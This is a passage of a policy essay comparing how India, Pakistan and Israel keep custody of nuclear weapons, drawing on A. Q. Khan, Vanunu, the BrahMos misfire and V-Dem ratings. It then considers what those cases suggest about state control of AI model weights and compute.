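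### Who wanted to strike first

Sagan's main South Asian example of preventive-war thinking comes from India, whose army had no nuclear weapons. In late 1986 the army began an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border, with about 250,000 troops, 1,500 tanks and live ammunition. Pakistan mobilised in response. Sagan believes the Indian army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed the exercise to provoke a Pakistani move that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. The usual explanation is that Pakistan misread a provocative exercise.

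Sagan relies partly on one of Sundarji's senior associates and on the memoirs of Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who commanded India's western army at the time. Hoon wrote that the exercise was a plan for war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know about it. Both accounts appeared more than a decade later. Sagan adds that India gave Pakistan incomplete notice of the exercise and did not use the military hotline to explain it. This fits his theory, but carelessness could also explain it.

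In January 1987 Gandhi himself considered attacking first, at a meeting with Sundarji and a few senior officials. An adviser from the defence ministry argued that India had too much to lose from another war, and this view prevailed. Civilian custody of the nuclear devices played no part in the outcome, which depended on Gandhi's authority over the army's conventional forces.

Pakistan's record is mixed too. In 1962 senior officers urged Ayub Khan, the military ruler, to attack India while it was fighting China, and he refused. In 1965 he went to war over Kashmir, and Sagan counts this as a preventive war. But Feroz Khan says that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then the civilian foreign minister, had designed the aggressive Kashmir policy with senior generals. The fighting at Kargil in 1999 is better evidence for Sagan, who cites it in *Sagan Responds* against Waltz's claim that nuclear states have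 never fought each other.

In Israel the best-known decisions to strike or prepare early came from civilians. In 1973 the defence minister, a civilian, proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration. In June 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin ordered the air raid that destroyed an Iraqi reactor, and he vowed to repeat it as often as necessary. Waltz thought the raid made Arab states more determined to get nuclear weapons. Israel had civilian custody and its elected leader still chose a preventive attack, although officers may well be more inclined to preventive war on average.

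### A. Q. Khan's sales

A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between the late 1980s and 2003, and his network gave Libya a bomb design. He had run Pakistan's enrichment laboratory at Kahuta since 1976, when Zulfikar Ali Bhutto promised him open-ended funding. This was a failure to control technology rather than warheads, but it did more to spread nuclear weapons than any other known failure in the three countries.

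Several people were in a position to stop A. Q. Khan. His network made its first known offer to Iran in 1987, under General Zia. The sales continued under the divided governments that followed, when, according to Feroz Khan, A. Q. Khan played the president, the prime minister and the army chief off against one another. They then continued under Musharraf's military rule.

The army defended Kahuta throughout, and Zia told the intelligence agencies to look for a spy who might sabotage the programme or help an outside attacker. These precautions were mainly against Western and Israeli interference. Guards watching for intruders may have paid less attention to what the laboratory's director was sending out.

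Whether senior officers knew about A. Q. Khan's sales is still in dispute. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said the government had not authorised them. Musharraf pardoned him the next day but kept him under house arrest. In 2008 Khan changed his story, telling reporters that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. Pakistani officials denied it. Khan also gave a Western contact a letter, supposedly written by a North Korean official in 1998, that described payments to senior Pakistani officers. The former army chief Jehangir Karamat, whom the letter named, called it false, and specialists disagreed about whether it was genuine.

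Henry Rowen, an American defence official, said that General Beg, then the army chief, told him in 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off aid. Beg denied this.

None of these witnesses is neutral. A. Q. Khan confessed under pressure from a government that wanted to blame one man, and he later had good reason to spread the blame. Feroz Khan, the former SPD officer, attributes the sales to "loose oversight", which would make the army negligent but not complicit. It seems unlikely that whole centrifuges left a plant under army guard without any officer noticing, but this does not show that the army as an institution approved the sales.

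Musharraf removed A. Q. Khan from the laboratory in 2001, and the SPD gradually took control of all the scientific organisations. The 2007 ordinance gave the National Command Authority legal power to audit their budgets and manage their projects. Control tightened slowly, and Khan's network was still supplying Libya in 2003, more than four years after the SPD began work. By then the network had suppliers and workshops abroad, which an audit at Kahuta would not have reached.

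The reform is the best evidence in these cases for military custody, because no comparable sale from Pakistan has come to light since the SPD took over. But a civilian auditor with the power to open crates could also have prevented such sales. The SPD now has no strong outside check, so its officers would be responsible for detecting any sale by their own colleagues.

### Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona, a civilian site, for about nine years. In 1985, not long before he lost his job, he smuggled in a camera and took nearly 60 photographs, many of them in the underground plant that separated plutonium. Security officials had already questioned him about his left-wing political activities, but he kept his access to the plant. He then took the film abroad, and the *Sunday Times* published his account in October 1986.

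Both the site's guards and the defence ministry's security officials were responsible for preventing Vanunu's leak. An army might have dealt with him sooner, because it can transfer a suspect soldier without explanation. But armies also employ people who become disillusioned, and screening never catches all of them. Sagan notes that the United States used to decertify 2.5 to 5 per cent of its nuclear personnel each year, for reasons including drug use and mental health. He found in 2001 that neither India nor Pakistan had a programme to screen personnel in this way, though Pakistani officials say they have since introduced one.

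How serious this failure was depends on what custody is for. Vanunu left the site with photographs but no plutonium or weapons. Israel lost some secrecy, and citizens and historians learned much of what they know about a programme the government would not discuss.

### The BrahMos misfire

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, from a base near Sirsa in northern India. It flew for about seven minutes and landed roughly 125 kilometres inside Pakistan, where it damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody. Two days later India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to UNB's *Three Indian Air Force officers sacked over missile 'misfire'* (2022).

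The air force's inquiry blamed people instead. It heard 16 witnesses and found that the missiles' combat connectors were still attached to a junction box while a crew was preparing a mobile launcher to join a road convoy for an inspection. The Economic Times, citing the air force's reply in court, reported that procedures issued a year earlier required the convoy commander to have the connectors disconnected before the launcher moved. Atia Ali Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, quotes a further finding that the combat crew knew the connectors were attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act".

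On 23 August 2022 the air force announced that the government had dismissed the three officers it held mainly responsible, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022) reported that one of them commanded the BrahMos unit.

Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, an engineer and one of the three, challenged his dismissal. In his petition, which NDTV quoted, he said that checking the connectors was not his job. He accused an air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding on-screen safety messages and ignoring a bright red warning that they were about to fire a live weapon. The air force replied that the air commodore was not in charge of the unit's operations, and that Sharma had been inside the launcher and had watched it happen. The Delhi High Court refused to suspend his dismissal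 while it considered the case.

If Sharma is right, the warnings worked but officers disregarded them, so more warnings would not have helped. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Sharma is right, because the air force investigated itself and the government used a special power to dismiss the officers without a trial. The Quint's *BrahMos 'Misfire'* points out that an inquiry can assign blame, but only a court martial can pass sentence. A trial would also have let the officers cross-examine witnesses.

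The government told the court in March 2023 that the accident could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. Civilian custody of nuclear cores would not have prevented the launch, since the missile was conventional and belonged to the air force. But if a crew made the same mistake with a nuclear-capable missile whose core was still at BARC, the missile could not cause a nuclear explosion. This is the strongest argument for India's arrangement, though two military organisations could keep the parts separate just as well.

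Civilians have had a similar accident. In January 2001 India's defence secretary, a senior civil servant, visited a missile factory in Hyderabad to discuss failures of the Milan, a short-range missile. Nobody had disconnected the circuits of the missile on display, and the plant manager accidentally touched the start button. Sagan recounts that the missile killed the official in charge of quality control and injured five others.

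### Attacks on Pakistani bases

Militants have fought their way into some of Pakistan's best-defended military sites. They attacked army headquarters in Rawalpindi in October 2009 and took hostages. In May 2011 they destroyed two surveillance aircraft at a naval air base in Karachi and held out for most of a night. In August 2012 they entered the Minhas air base at Kamra, north-west of the capital.

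There is no public evidence that any of these attackers reached a nuclear weapon or were looking for one. Press reports described Kamra as a possible storage site, but the Pakistani military denied this. In 2009 the British analyst Shaun Gregory argued that militants had already attacked three places with nuclear connections, at Sargodha, Kamra and Wah. Those attacks hit the gates of an arms factory and buses carrying air force staff and children, and the bombers do not seem to have entered any storage area. The attacks show that militants could kill people near sensitive sites, which is much easier than stealing a guarded warhead stored in several parts.

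The attempt to seize a navy frigate in Karachi in September 2014 is more worrying for custody, because serving naval officers took part. Strong fences and extra guards do little to stop people who have passes. But the SPD has its own guards and vetting, so infiltrating the navy would not by itself give anyone access to the warheads.

A civilian agency would face the same militants and would probably have fewer troops. Its stores might be less obvious targets than an air base, but it would have to call on the army if fighters broke in. The danger would be greatest in a crisis with India. Feroz Khan explains that dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy but more exposed to accidents and theft than weapons in storage. Civilians would face the same trade-off if they had to move the weapons out of storage.

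### Would a different custodian have helped?

| Failure | Custodian | Responsible for checking | Would a different custodian have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan's sales, 1987 to 2003 | A largely autonomous laboratory under army guard | Zia; later the president, prime minister and army chief; finally the SPD | Possibly, but only one that inspected what the laboratory sent abroad |
| Vanunu's photographs, 1985 | A civilian nuclear site | The site's guards and the defence ministry | Doubtful, though an army might have moved him sooner |
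| Milan accident, 2001 | A missile factory | The factory's managers | Doubtful, since an air force unit made a similar mistake |
| BrahMos misfire, 2022 | An air force unit | The unit's own officers | Not for a conventional missile; separate custody of the core would prevent a nuclear explosion |
| Attacks on Pakistani bases, 2007 to 2014 | The armed forces | Military guards and intelligence | Probably not, and no known attack reached a nuclear weapon |

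Supervision was weak in most of these cases, which supports the third view. But outsiders had some responsibility for security at both Kahuta and Dimona, and they missed what was happening. Their job was to protect secrets and keep enemies out, and nobody seems to have been assigned to question the people in charge. An inspector needs access, technical knowledge and protection against losing the job for reporting bad news, as happened to India's nuclear regulator.

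Each such inspector is another person who could leak secrets, so a government might reasonably prefer a few trusted custodians to a larger group that includes auditors. None of the three countries has had a strong and fully independent inspector of its nuclear weapons, so their history provides no direct evidence of whether one would have prevented these failures.

### A short and secret record

The best-known failures became public because equipment, film or a missile crossed a border. Libya gave up the equipment A. Q. Khan had sold it, Vanunu carried his film abroad, and an Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. If a technician dropped a warhead inside a storage site, no foreigner would see it, and any of the three governments would have good reasons to keep quiet. The public record therefore probably overrepresents leaks and stray missiles and underrepresents storage accidents, which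 depend most directly on the custodian.

Even a near miss that becomes public can be hard to interpret. Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests in May 1998, intelligence officers told Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. The officers may have misidentified a stray fighter or an Israeli cargo plane. Sagan also considers whether they invented or exaggerated the threat to push Sharif into testing, which would be a serious abuse by military officers rather than an honest mistake. No published evidence shows which explanation is right.

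No country has suffered an unauthorised nuclear use, but this is weak evidence of safety. If, for illustration, the yearly risk were 1 per cent in India and 2 per cent in Pakistan, the chance of no unauthorised use in the 28 years since both countries' 1998 tests would be about 75 per cent for India and 57 per cent for Pakistan. Even with Pakistan's risk twice as high as India's, the most likely result would be no unauthorised use in either country.

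Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. The same asymmetry makes Sagan's prediction hard to refute. He wrote that these organisations would "someday" fail but gave no date, so another decade without a failure would fit both his theory and Waltz's.

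## How well the three explanations fit the record

None of the three explanations fits all three countries. The civil-military explanation fits Pakistan well and Israel badly, while the reverse is true of the founders explanation. The threat explanation never clearly fails, but partly because it predicts little about weapons stored on land.

### The score by country and period

The table splits each country's history at dates when custody changed or there was good reason to change it. "No test" marks a period that the founders explanation takes as its starting point and so cannot get wrong.

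| Country and period | Who held the weapons or their key parts | Civil-military balance | Threat and technology | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1977–93 | Scientists, under Zia and then under a civilian president and the army chief | Partly | Partly | No test |
| Pakistan, 1993–99 | Army headquarters | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Pakistan, since 1999 | Strategic Plans Division (SPD) | Fits | Fits | Partly |
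| India, 1989–98 | Civilian scientists | Fits | Partly | No test |
| India, 1998–2018 | BARC and DRDO | Partly | Fits | Fits |
| India, since 2018 | BARC and DRDO on land, possibly the navy at sea | Partly | Fits | Partly |
| Israel, 1967–91 | Minhal | Against | Partly | Fits |
| Israel, since 1991 | Minhal, then probably the atomic energy commission | Against | Partly | Fits |

Several of these scores could reasonably be different. Israel counts against the civil-military explanation because Narang judges that its politicians trust the army. But Ben-Gurion kept the generals out of the Dimona project because he expected some of them to oppose it. If that counts as distrust, Israel's early period partly fits the explanation. Pakistan's record since 1999 fits the founders explanation only if Zia's personal control of the programme counts as army control.

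The threat explanation has the best total, with four fits and no failures, but two of those fits are weak evidence for it. It holds that civilians *can* keep weapons on land when a country is fairly secure, which is compatible with either civilian or military custody. If India had given its cores to the army in 2003, the threat explanation would have scored just as well. It makes firm predictions only about exposed countries such as Pakistan and about weapons at sea.

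### What changed, and when

Comparing a country with its own past is a better test than comparing it with its neighbours, because geography and much of its history stay the same.

The army's strength accounts for Pakistan's 1993 transfer better than the threat explanation does, because the president handed over the files in a domestic crisis, just after the army had pressed him to resign. The timing does fit the threat explanation, since in Narang's view Pakistan had lost the United States as a reliable patron two years earlier. India's superior forces may also help explain why later prime ministers left the files where they were.

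In Israel, the Minhal kept custody after the 1991 Gulf War, despite the missile attacks and the new chief of staff's bid to control the nuclear directorate. This supports the founders explanation, but the old arrangement survived partly because a civilian was able to refuse a general.

The most informative dates for India are 1998 and 2003, when custody apparently stayed the same. The 1998 tests ended the need to hide the programme from the army, and in 2003 the Strategic Forces Command gave the government a military body that could have taken the warheads, but the cores reportedly remained at BARC. The only likely transfer since then is to submarines. Technology seems to have changed custody only where separate storage became impractical.

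### Regime type and the V-Dem ratings

If democracy produced civilian custody, custody should change when a country becomes more or less democratic. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg uses the judgements of several thousand experts to classify countries each year as liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies or closed autocracies. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections but lack sufficiently free and fair voting or enough freedom of expression and association. V-Dem also gives each country a yearly score from 0 to 1 for liberal democracy, which includes courts and a legislature that can restrain the government.

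The ratings for 2025 come from Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*.

| Country | Category in 2025 | Liberal democracy score | Custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 | Military |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | 0.59 | Civilians, by Cohen's account |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | Military |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 | Civilians for most weapons |
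| Pakistan | Electoral autocracy | 0.18 | Military |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 | Military |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | Military, under party control |

Regime type alone cannot explain why Israel and the United States, which have almost the same regime score, have different custodians, or why India and Pakistan, which are in the same regime category, do too.

The changes over time point the same way.

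| Country | Changes of regime or rating | Known or likely changes of custody |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Coups in 1977 and 1999; elected governments from 1988 and 2008; a decline in V-Dem's scores after 2014 | Zia takes over the programme in 1977; army headquarters in 1993; SPD in 1998–99 |
| India | On the borderline of democracy in 2015; borderline autocracy in 2017; clear autocracy by 2019 | Possibly some warheads at sea, at an unknown date after 2018 |
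| Israel | Loses its status as a liberal democracy in 2023 | Government abolishes the Minhal around 2011 |

In Pakistan, control of the programme changed with the regime in 1977, when Zia overthrew Bhutto, and partly in 1988, when a civilian president took over. After that, changes in control no longer matched changes of regime. The army got the files during a period of elected governments, and the SPD was already working when Musharraf seized power. Neither the coup of 1999 nor the return of elected government in 2008 ended military control of the weapons.

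India's case is harder to read because the dates are close. The Wire reports the steps by which V-Dem reclassified the country between 2015 and 2019, and Arihant's first announced patrol fell in the middle of them. But India had launched the submarine's hull in 2009, when V-Dem still rated the country a democracy, so the later decline can't be the reason for building it. By Nord and colleagues' figures, India's liberal democracy score has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, from about where the United States is now. BARC and DRDO reportedly kept most of the warheads' parts throughout. (One sentence in the V-Dem report calls India an electoral democracy since 2017. This looks like a slip, since the report's table and the rest of its text list India as an autocracy.)

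Israel changed its nuclear organisation while it was still a liberal democracy, and there is no sign that losing that status changed custody. However, only three years have passed since the loss, and Israel could move its warheads without outsiders finding out.

V-Dem's categories are crude. In a commentary printed in the same report, four of the project's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between them arbitrary. The ratings also partly reflect the civil-military balance, because V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice. An army that dominates a government should therefore lower the country's rating, which would make military custody and autocracy appear to go together even if one did not cause the other. The absence of that pattern in these three countries is therefore stronger evidence against the regime-type explanation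 than it would otherwise be.

### Four other nuclear states

The **United States** moved custody from civilians to the military in about ten years while remaining a democracy. The army ran the wartime bomb project, but Congress gave peacetime custody to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in 1946. Feaver's *Guarding the guardians*, a study of American custody, dates the origin of assertive control to these years. The White House aide Sam Belk forwarded a short version of the AEC's own history of the later transfers in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). Bombs without their cores went to bases in Britain in August 1950. President Truman authorised a further transfer in April 1951, and in June 1953 President Eisenhower let the military have enough nuclear components to match the non-nuclear parts it already held. By October 1954 the military had asked for about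 45 per cent of the stockpile, and by 1961 the AEC held less than 10 per cent.

For a time the US Atomic Energy Commission kept custody in name only. Under an agreement of June 1956, military officers could act as its "custodians", and crews could load complete weapons into aircraft. Civilian custody on an Indian submarine could become just as nominal. Belk thought the commission was using its written history to argue, poorly, for keeping custody, so that history may exaggerate how much civilians had lost. The American case supports the threat explanation, since the military wanted weapons dispersed and ready. It also fits Feaver's view that civilians who trust their officers will delegate. It counts against the founders explanation twice, because the army lost custody to the commission, which then lost it to the armed forces.

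The **Soviet Union** gave custody of its nuclear weapons to the military and had others monitor the officers. *12th Main Directorate*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page from 2000, traces the military custodian to the period after the first Soviet test in 1949, when the body that had coordinated atomic work for the Council of Ministers merged with a department of the defence ministry. In a chapter in Born and colleagues, the Russian specialist Alexei Arbatov describes how the Communist Party checked the officers' loyalty through its own political directorate and the KGB, the state security service. CIA (1963), a raw intelligence report, records one source's claim that an artillery directorate stored the warheads and that a general coordinated the security of the sites with the KGB. The FAS page and the CIA report name different directorates, but both place the warheads in military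 custody.

The checks may also have constrained the country's leader. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter based on the few open reports about the system, explains that a launch order could normally go out only after the early-warning system had signalled an attack. For a first strike, the leader and the defence minister would both have had to order staff to generate that signal by hand. The Soviet case weakens the simple version of the civil-military explanation, because rulers who distrusted their officers still let them store the warheads, using surveillance as an alternative to civilian custody. The directorate that stored the warheads also outlasted the Soviet regime. *Where the weapons are* (2017) maps 12 national storage sites and about 35 smaller ones in Russia, all maintained by that directorate.

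**South Africa** resembles Israel. Its atomic energy organisation built the first device, but in 1979 the government gave the weapons programme to Armscor, a state arms company that answered to the defence minister and was separate from the armed forces. Armscor made the usable weapons and kept them until President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled around 1990. Prime Minister P. W. Botha, a former defence minister who relied heavily on his generals, had no obvious reason to fear them. The case therefore counts against the civil-military explanation and supports the one based on founders, if the founder is whoever made the first usable weapons. It also fits what Narang expects of a country with a catalytic posture. South Africa gave up its weapons before its first fully democratic election in 1994, so nobody knows whether a new regime would have changed the custodian.

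**China** tested its first bomb in 1964, after a civilian ministry had built it. Soldiers now run the central warhead store, which counts against the founders explanation. The party controls them through the Central Military Commission, whose chair has usually also led the party. Bates Gill and Evan Medeiros, writing in the volume edited by Born and colleagues, equate civilian control in China with party control, since every member of the commission belongs to the party. They describe direct and tightly held channels between the leaders and the nuclear units. They add that China's early leaders had been war heroes, while later ones have had to keep their authority over officers through bargaining and appointments. China's case supports the idea that rulers who can choose and dismiss commanders have less need for civilian custodians. Gill and Medeiros thought in 2010 that mobile missiles and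 submarines might require China to delegate more, as the threat explanation would predict.

India and Israel look unusual beside these cases and Britain. In the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, the military eventually gained custody of weapons that other organisations had developed or manufactured. In South Africa, India and Israel, the makers kept custody, and all three countries hid their arsenals for years. Secrecy may therefore itself be a cause, as Kampani's work on India suggests. But Pakistan had not declared its weapons when army headquarters took over in 1993, and India's scientists kept the cores after India declared its weapons in 1998. Secrecy seems to explain who first has custody better than how long they keep it.

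### A combined account

The three explanations fit the record better together than any one does alone. The founders set the initial custody arrangements. Enemies and new technology then create pressure to give the weapons to the people who would fire them, and the civil-military balance determines whether that happens.

The military can then gain custody in two ways. An army may be strong enough to take the weapons or to make refusal difficult, as in Pakistan, or civilians may be confident enough to hand them over, as in the United States and Britain. The weapons stay with their makers when civilians can refuse the army and have a reason to. In India the reason may be distrust of officers, and in Israel it included a promise to the United States.

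This account fits the main dates fairly well. Pakistan's army was strong enough to get the weapons in 1993, while Israel's chief of staff could not get sole control of the nuclear directorate in 1991. Indian civilians have apparently kept custody of the cores on land and may have accepted military custody only at sea.

Unlike any of its parts alone, the combined account also implies that once soldiers have the weapons, a change in the civil-military balance should not be enough to return them to civilian custody, because the army will have built its own stores and trained its own staff. Pakistan since 2008 is consistent with this, but it is a weak test because elected governments there have never clearly dominated the army. A better test would be a country where civilians gained firm control of a previously dominant army that held nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear states provides one.

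### What the combined account does not explain

Israel is the biggest problem for the account. Its civilians trust the army, it has fought several wars, and its submarines make military custody more convenient. The account therefore predicts that civilians would hand custody to the military, as they did in Britain, but the best available evidence is that they kept it at least until about 2011. The secret 1969 understanding with Washington can explain this, but it is not one of the account's three causes. Adding a special reason whenever a country does not fit would make the account impossible to refute.

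The account is also vague about timing. It predicts change under "enough" pressure, so it needs a way to measure in advance how much is enough. The United States moved most of its stockpile to the military within about ten years of the first transfers, while India has faced an openly nuclear-armed Pakistan for 28 years and has reportedly moved very little of its stockpile to the military. America's arsenal was far larger, which made it harder to keep the weapons in a few civilian vaults. But size can't explain why Pakistan and India differ, because their arsenals are similar in size.

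This explanation also leaves little room for individual choices. Ishaq Khan himself chose to hand over the files, though the Pakistani army might have got custody anyway. Moshe Arens refused his chief of staff, where another Israeli minister might have given way. With so few such decisions across the three countries, one person's judgement can be mistaken for a general cause.

The small number of countries also limits how well the record can test the three explanations. If each cause is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, and three countries can cover at most three of them. An analyst who can also choose how much weight to give each cause has three adjustable numbers to match three outcomes, so some set of weights will fit almost any record. Adding five more nuclear states helps, but less than five independent cases would, because several of them share the same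 conditions.

The cases are not independent either. Born and colleagues observe in their introduction that new nuclear states have sometimes learned from older ones. Summarising the Indian chapter, they describe India's 1999 draft doctrine as largely patterned on those of the five recognised nuclear powers. The United States directly influenced Israel's decision to keep its weapons unassembled. Two countries may therefore have similar arrangements because of imitation or outside pressure, rather than because the same cause operated in both.

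### Documents that would test it

A few documents would help more than another comparison of countries in choosing between the explanations. For Pakistan, the most useful would be whatever Ishaq Khan and General Waheed signed or recorded in July 1993. If the president gave the army the programme because he thought war with India was near, that would support the threat explanation. If he did so because the army would have taken it anyway, that would support the civil-military explanation. The records could also show that scientists had asked for army protection, which would fit neither explanation very well.

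For India, the key evidence would be the cabinet papers from 1998 to 2003, when the government created a nuclear command and apparently left the cores at BARC. If the armed forces asked for the cores and were refused because officers might become too powerful, that would support the civil-military explanation. If they were refused because only BARC's staff knew how to maintain the cores, that would support the founders explanation. The custody order for the first armed submarine patrol, if there was one, would show whether ministers believed they were handing over the warheads or only lending them.

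The 1966 papers that founded Israel's Minhal would show whom it was supposed to obey. The order that abolished it around 2011 matters more for the comparison, because it would show whether civilians still hold all the key parts of the weapons. If the army received those parts after 45 years of civilian custody, the founders explanation would lose its best example, and the combined account would look stronger than it does now.

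Governments can release such records without revealing where their weapons are. OASOD's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), written by the Pentagon office responsible for atomic energy, is public, with much of the text removed, including many exact numbers. It still describes in detail how civilians and officers negotiated physical control. A Pakistani, Indian or Israeli equivalent could leave out every number and storage site and still show who asked for the weapons, who objected and why.

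## What the cases suggest about who would control AI in newer AI powers

India, Israel, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia all want to become AI powers, though they are well behind the United States and China. The first three have already settled which organisations keep their nuclear weapons, but those organisations have not so far ended up with their country's most capable AI, with the possible exception of Pakistan's. Companies own most of the large computers, and several of those companies are American.

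### Where the comparison breaks down

A government can lock up a nuclear arsenal because fissile material is scarce, a weapon's parts work only when assembled, and the weapons can sit untouched for months. AI models differ on all three points.

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The largest model that the Indian company Sarvam AI had launched by August 2026 has 105 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 210 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, whereas a missing plutonium core would show up at the next inventory.

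A warhead can deter an enemy while it sits in a vault, but an AI model is useful only when it is running. Its weights have to be in the memory of many servers, and engineers need access to keep those servers working. The custodian of a popular model therefore has to protect something that thousands of people use every day.

Most AI developers in the newer AI powers are companies with customers and foreign investors. In all three nuclear programmes, by contrast, the state paid for the work and owned the weapons, even when its branches disagreed about who should keep them.

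In some ways model weights are more like the centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan sold than like the warheads Pakistan's army guards, because someone can sell a copy of either weights or designs and keep the original. But Khan's customers needed years and large factories to enrich uranium using his designs, while a buyer of stolen weights needs only computers, which are sold openly in most countries.

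### Published arguments about the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies heavily on nuclear history. It calls for governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and to protect the weights of the best models from theft. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explains why chips might suit this kind of control. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can refuse buyers, officials can count chips, and very few companies can make the best ones.

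The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments cannot keep powerful models in a few hands for long, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. They also think trying to do so would make society more fragile, since everyone would depend on a few holders never losing control. They would prefer that governments prepare for many people to have capable AI.

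The argument from chips is convincing for the newest and largest models, which need thousands of chips to train, but much weaker for a model that has already been released. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) titled a November post "Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too". Qwen is a family of Chinese models, and the 27 billion weights of this one fit on a laptop, so an inspector counting data centres would not find it.

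### Could a government divide a model like a warhead?

A government could try to copy India's divided custody of warheads by putting different bodies in charge of a model's weights, the computers that run it and decisions to deploy it.

| Part of an AI system | Closest nuclear equivalent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The core | Anyone who has had them once may have kept a copy |
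| Computing power | Missiles and aircraft | The same chips run any model, and running one takes far fewer than training it |
| A key that decrypts the weights | The code for a permissive action link | It does not protect copies made before encryption |
| Authority to deploy | Use authority | People use a model constantly, so nobody can approve each use |

The key is the most promising of these. The custodian would encrypt the weights, and the data centre would store only the encrypted file. The custodian would send the key only after verifying that the chips had approved software on them. The chips would then decrypt the weights inside protected memory that the data centre's staff cannot read. The custodian could prevent the model from restarting by refusing to send the key again.

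If India's IT ministry held the key and a private company owned the chips, a general would need the help of both to run the model. This arrangement would also raise the always/never problem again, because an army that depended on a key from New Delhi couldn't use the model if an attack cut the connection. The army would have good reason to ask for its own copy of the key, just as submarine crews have good reason to ask for launch codes.

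Dividing control of an AI model fails if a general can download another that is almost as good. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Indian companies are considering the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The companies could run these models on computers in India. Dividing control therefore restricts only the abilities a model has beyond those of the best downloadable one. That gap may be small for translating documents and large for finding flaws in an enemy's software.

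### India

The Indian government has published much more about AI than about its warheads. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion). In early 2026, PIB, the government's press office, reported that the programme offered more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Researchers and start-ups can rent one for ₹65 an hour.

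The ministry pays part of the rent but doesn't own the chips. Fourteen companies won bids to supply them, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), and these companies may sell spare capacity abroad. The government has ordered its own machine, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops, for a state data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to the arithmetic normally used in training, the machine will be about as powerful as 1,100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small fraction of what the companies own.

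The companies also keep the models. In August 2026 a junior minister told parliament that the government had selected 20 proposals for Indian models and that the applicants would retain the intellectual property. The same reply, reported by the news agency ANI in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), put the subsidised computing for 237 projects at 9.3 million GPU hours. If they used every chip in the scheme at once, those projects would finish in about ten days, so the subsidy gives the ministry only limited influence over what the owners do with their machines. The government may also take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, but a stake that small would not let it direct the company.

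Military AI has separate institutions. The defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency in 2019, and Digital Watch's *India deploys AI to modernise its military operations* says they steer the work. But officers have written the more recent rules. Pubby's *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (2026) reports that the Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, a joint body of the three services, drew up a policy that accepts autonomous weapons but promises "meaningful human oversight".

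In October 2026 the same headquarters signed a five-year pact with Sarvam, which will build AI for the army, navy and air force. Prokerala's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) lists target acquisition among the ministry's priorities for military AI, with humans keeping control of operational decisions. The three services will share the same underlying models, on what the company calls sovereign infrastructure.

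If that means the military's own computers, officers will have physical custody of complete models. Sarvam already sells a product for this purpose, called Chanakya. Mondaq's *Defence Dispatch March 2026* (2026) describes the product, launched that month, as "air-gapped", meaning it runs on the customer's premises with no link to outside networks. A soldier using it would not need a scientist from another agency to bring the missing part.

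### Israel

Israel is more open about AI than about nuclear weapons, though much of what the public knows about its military use of AI comes from journalists. Under a 2021 contract, Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the government, including the defence establishment, from data centres in Israel. In 2025 a government agency chose Nebius, a company based in Amsterdam, to build a national supercomputer for researchers and businesses.

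The army also builds AI itself. In March 2025 the *Guardian* and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, was training a language model on Arabic conversations it had intercepted. Their sources were people familiar with the project. The unit did not leave the job to a company because no company could lawfully collect the data.

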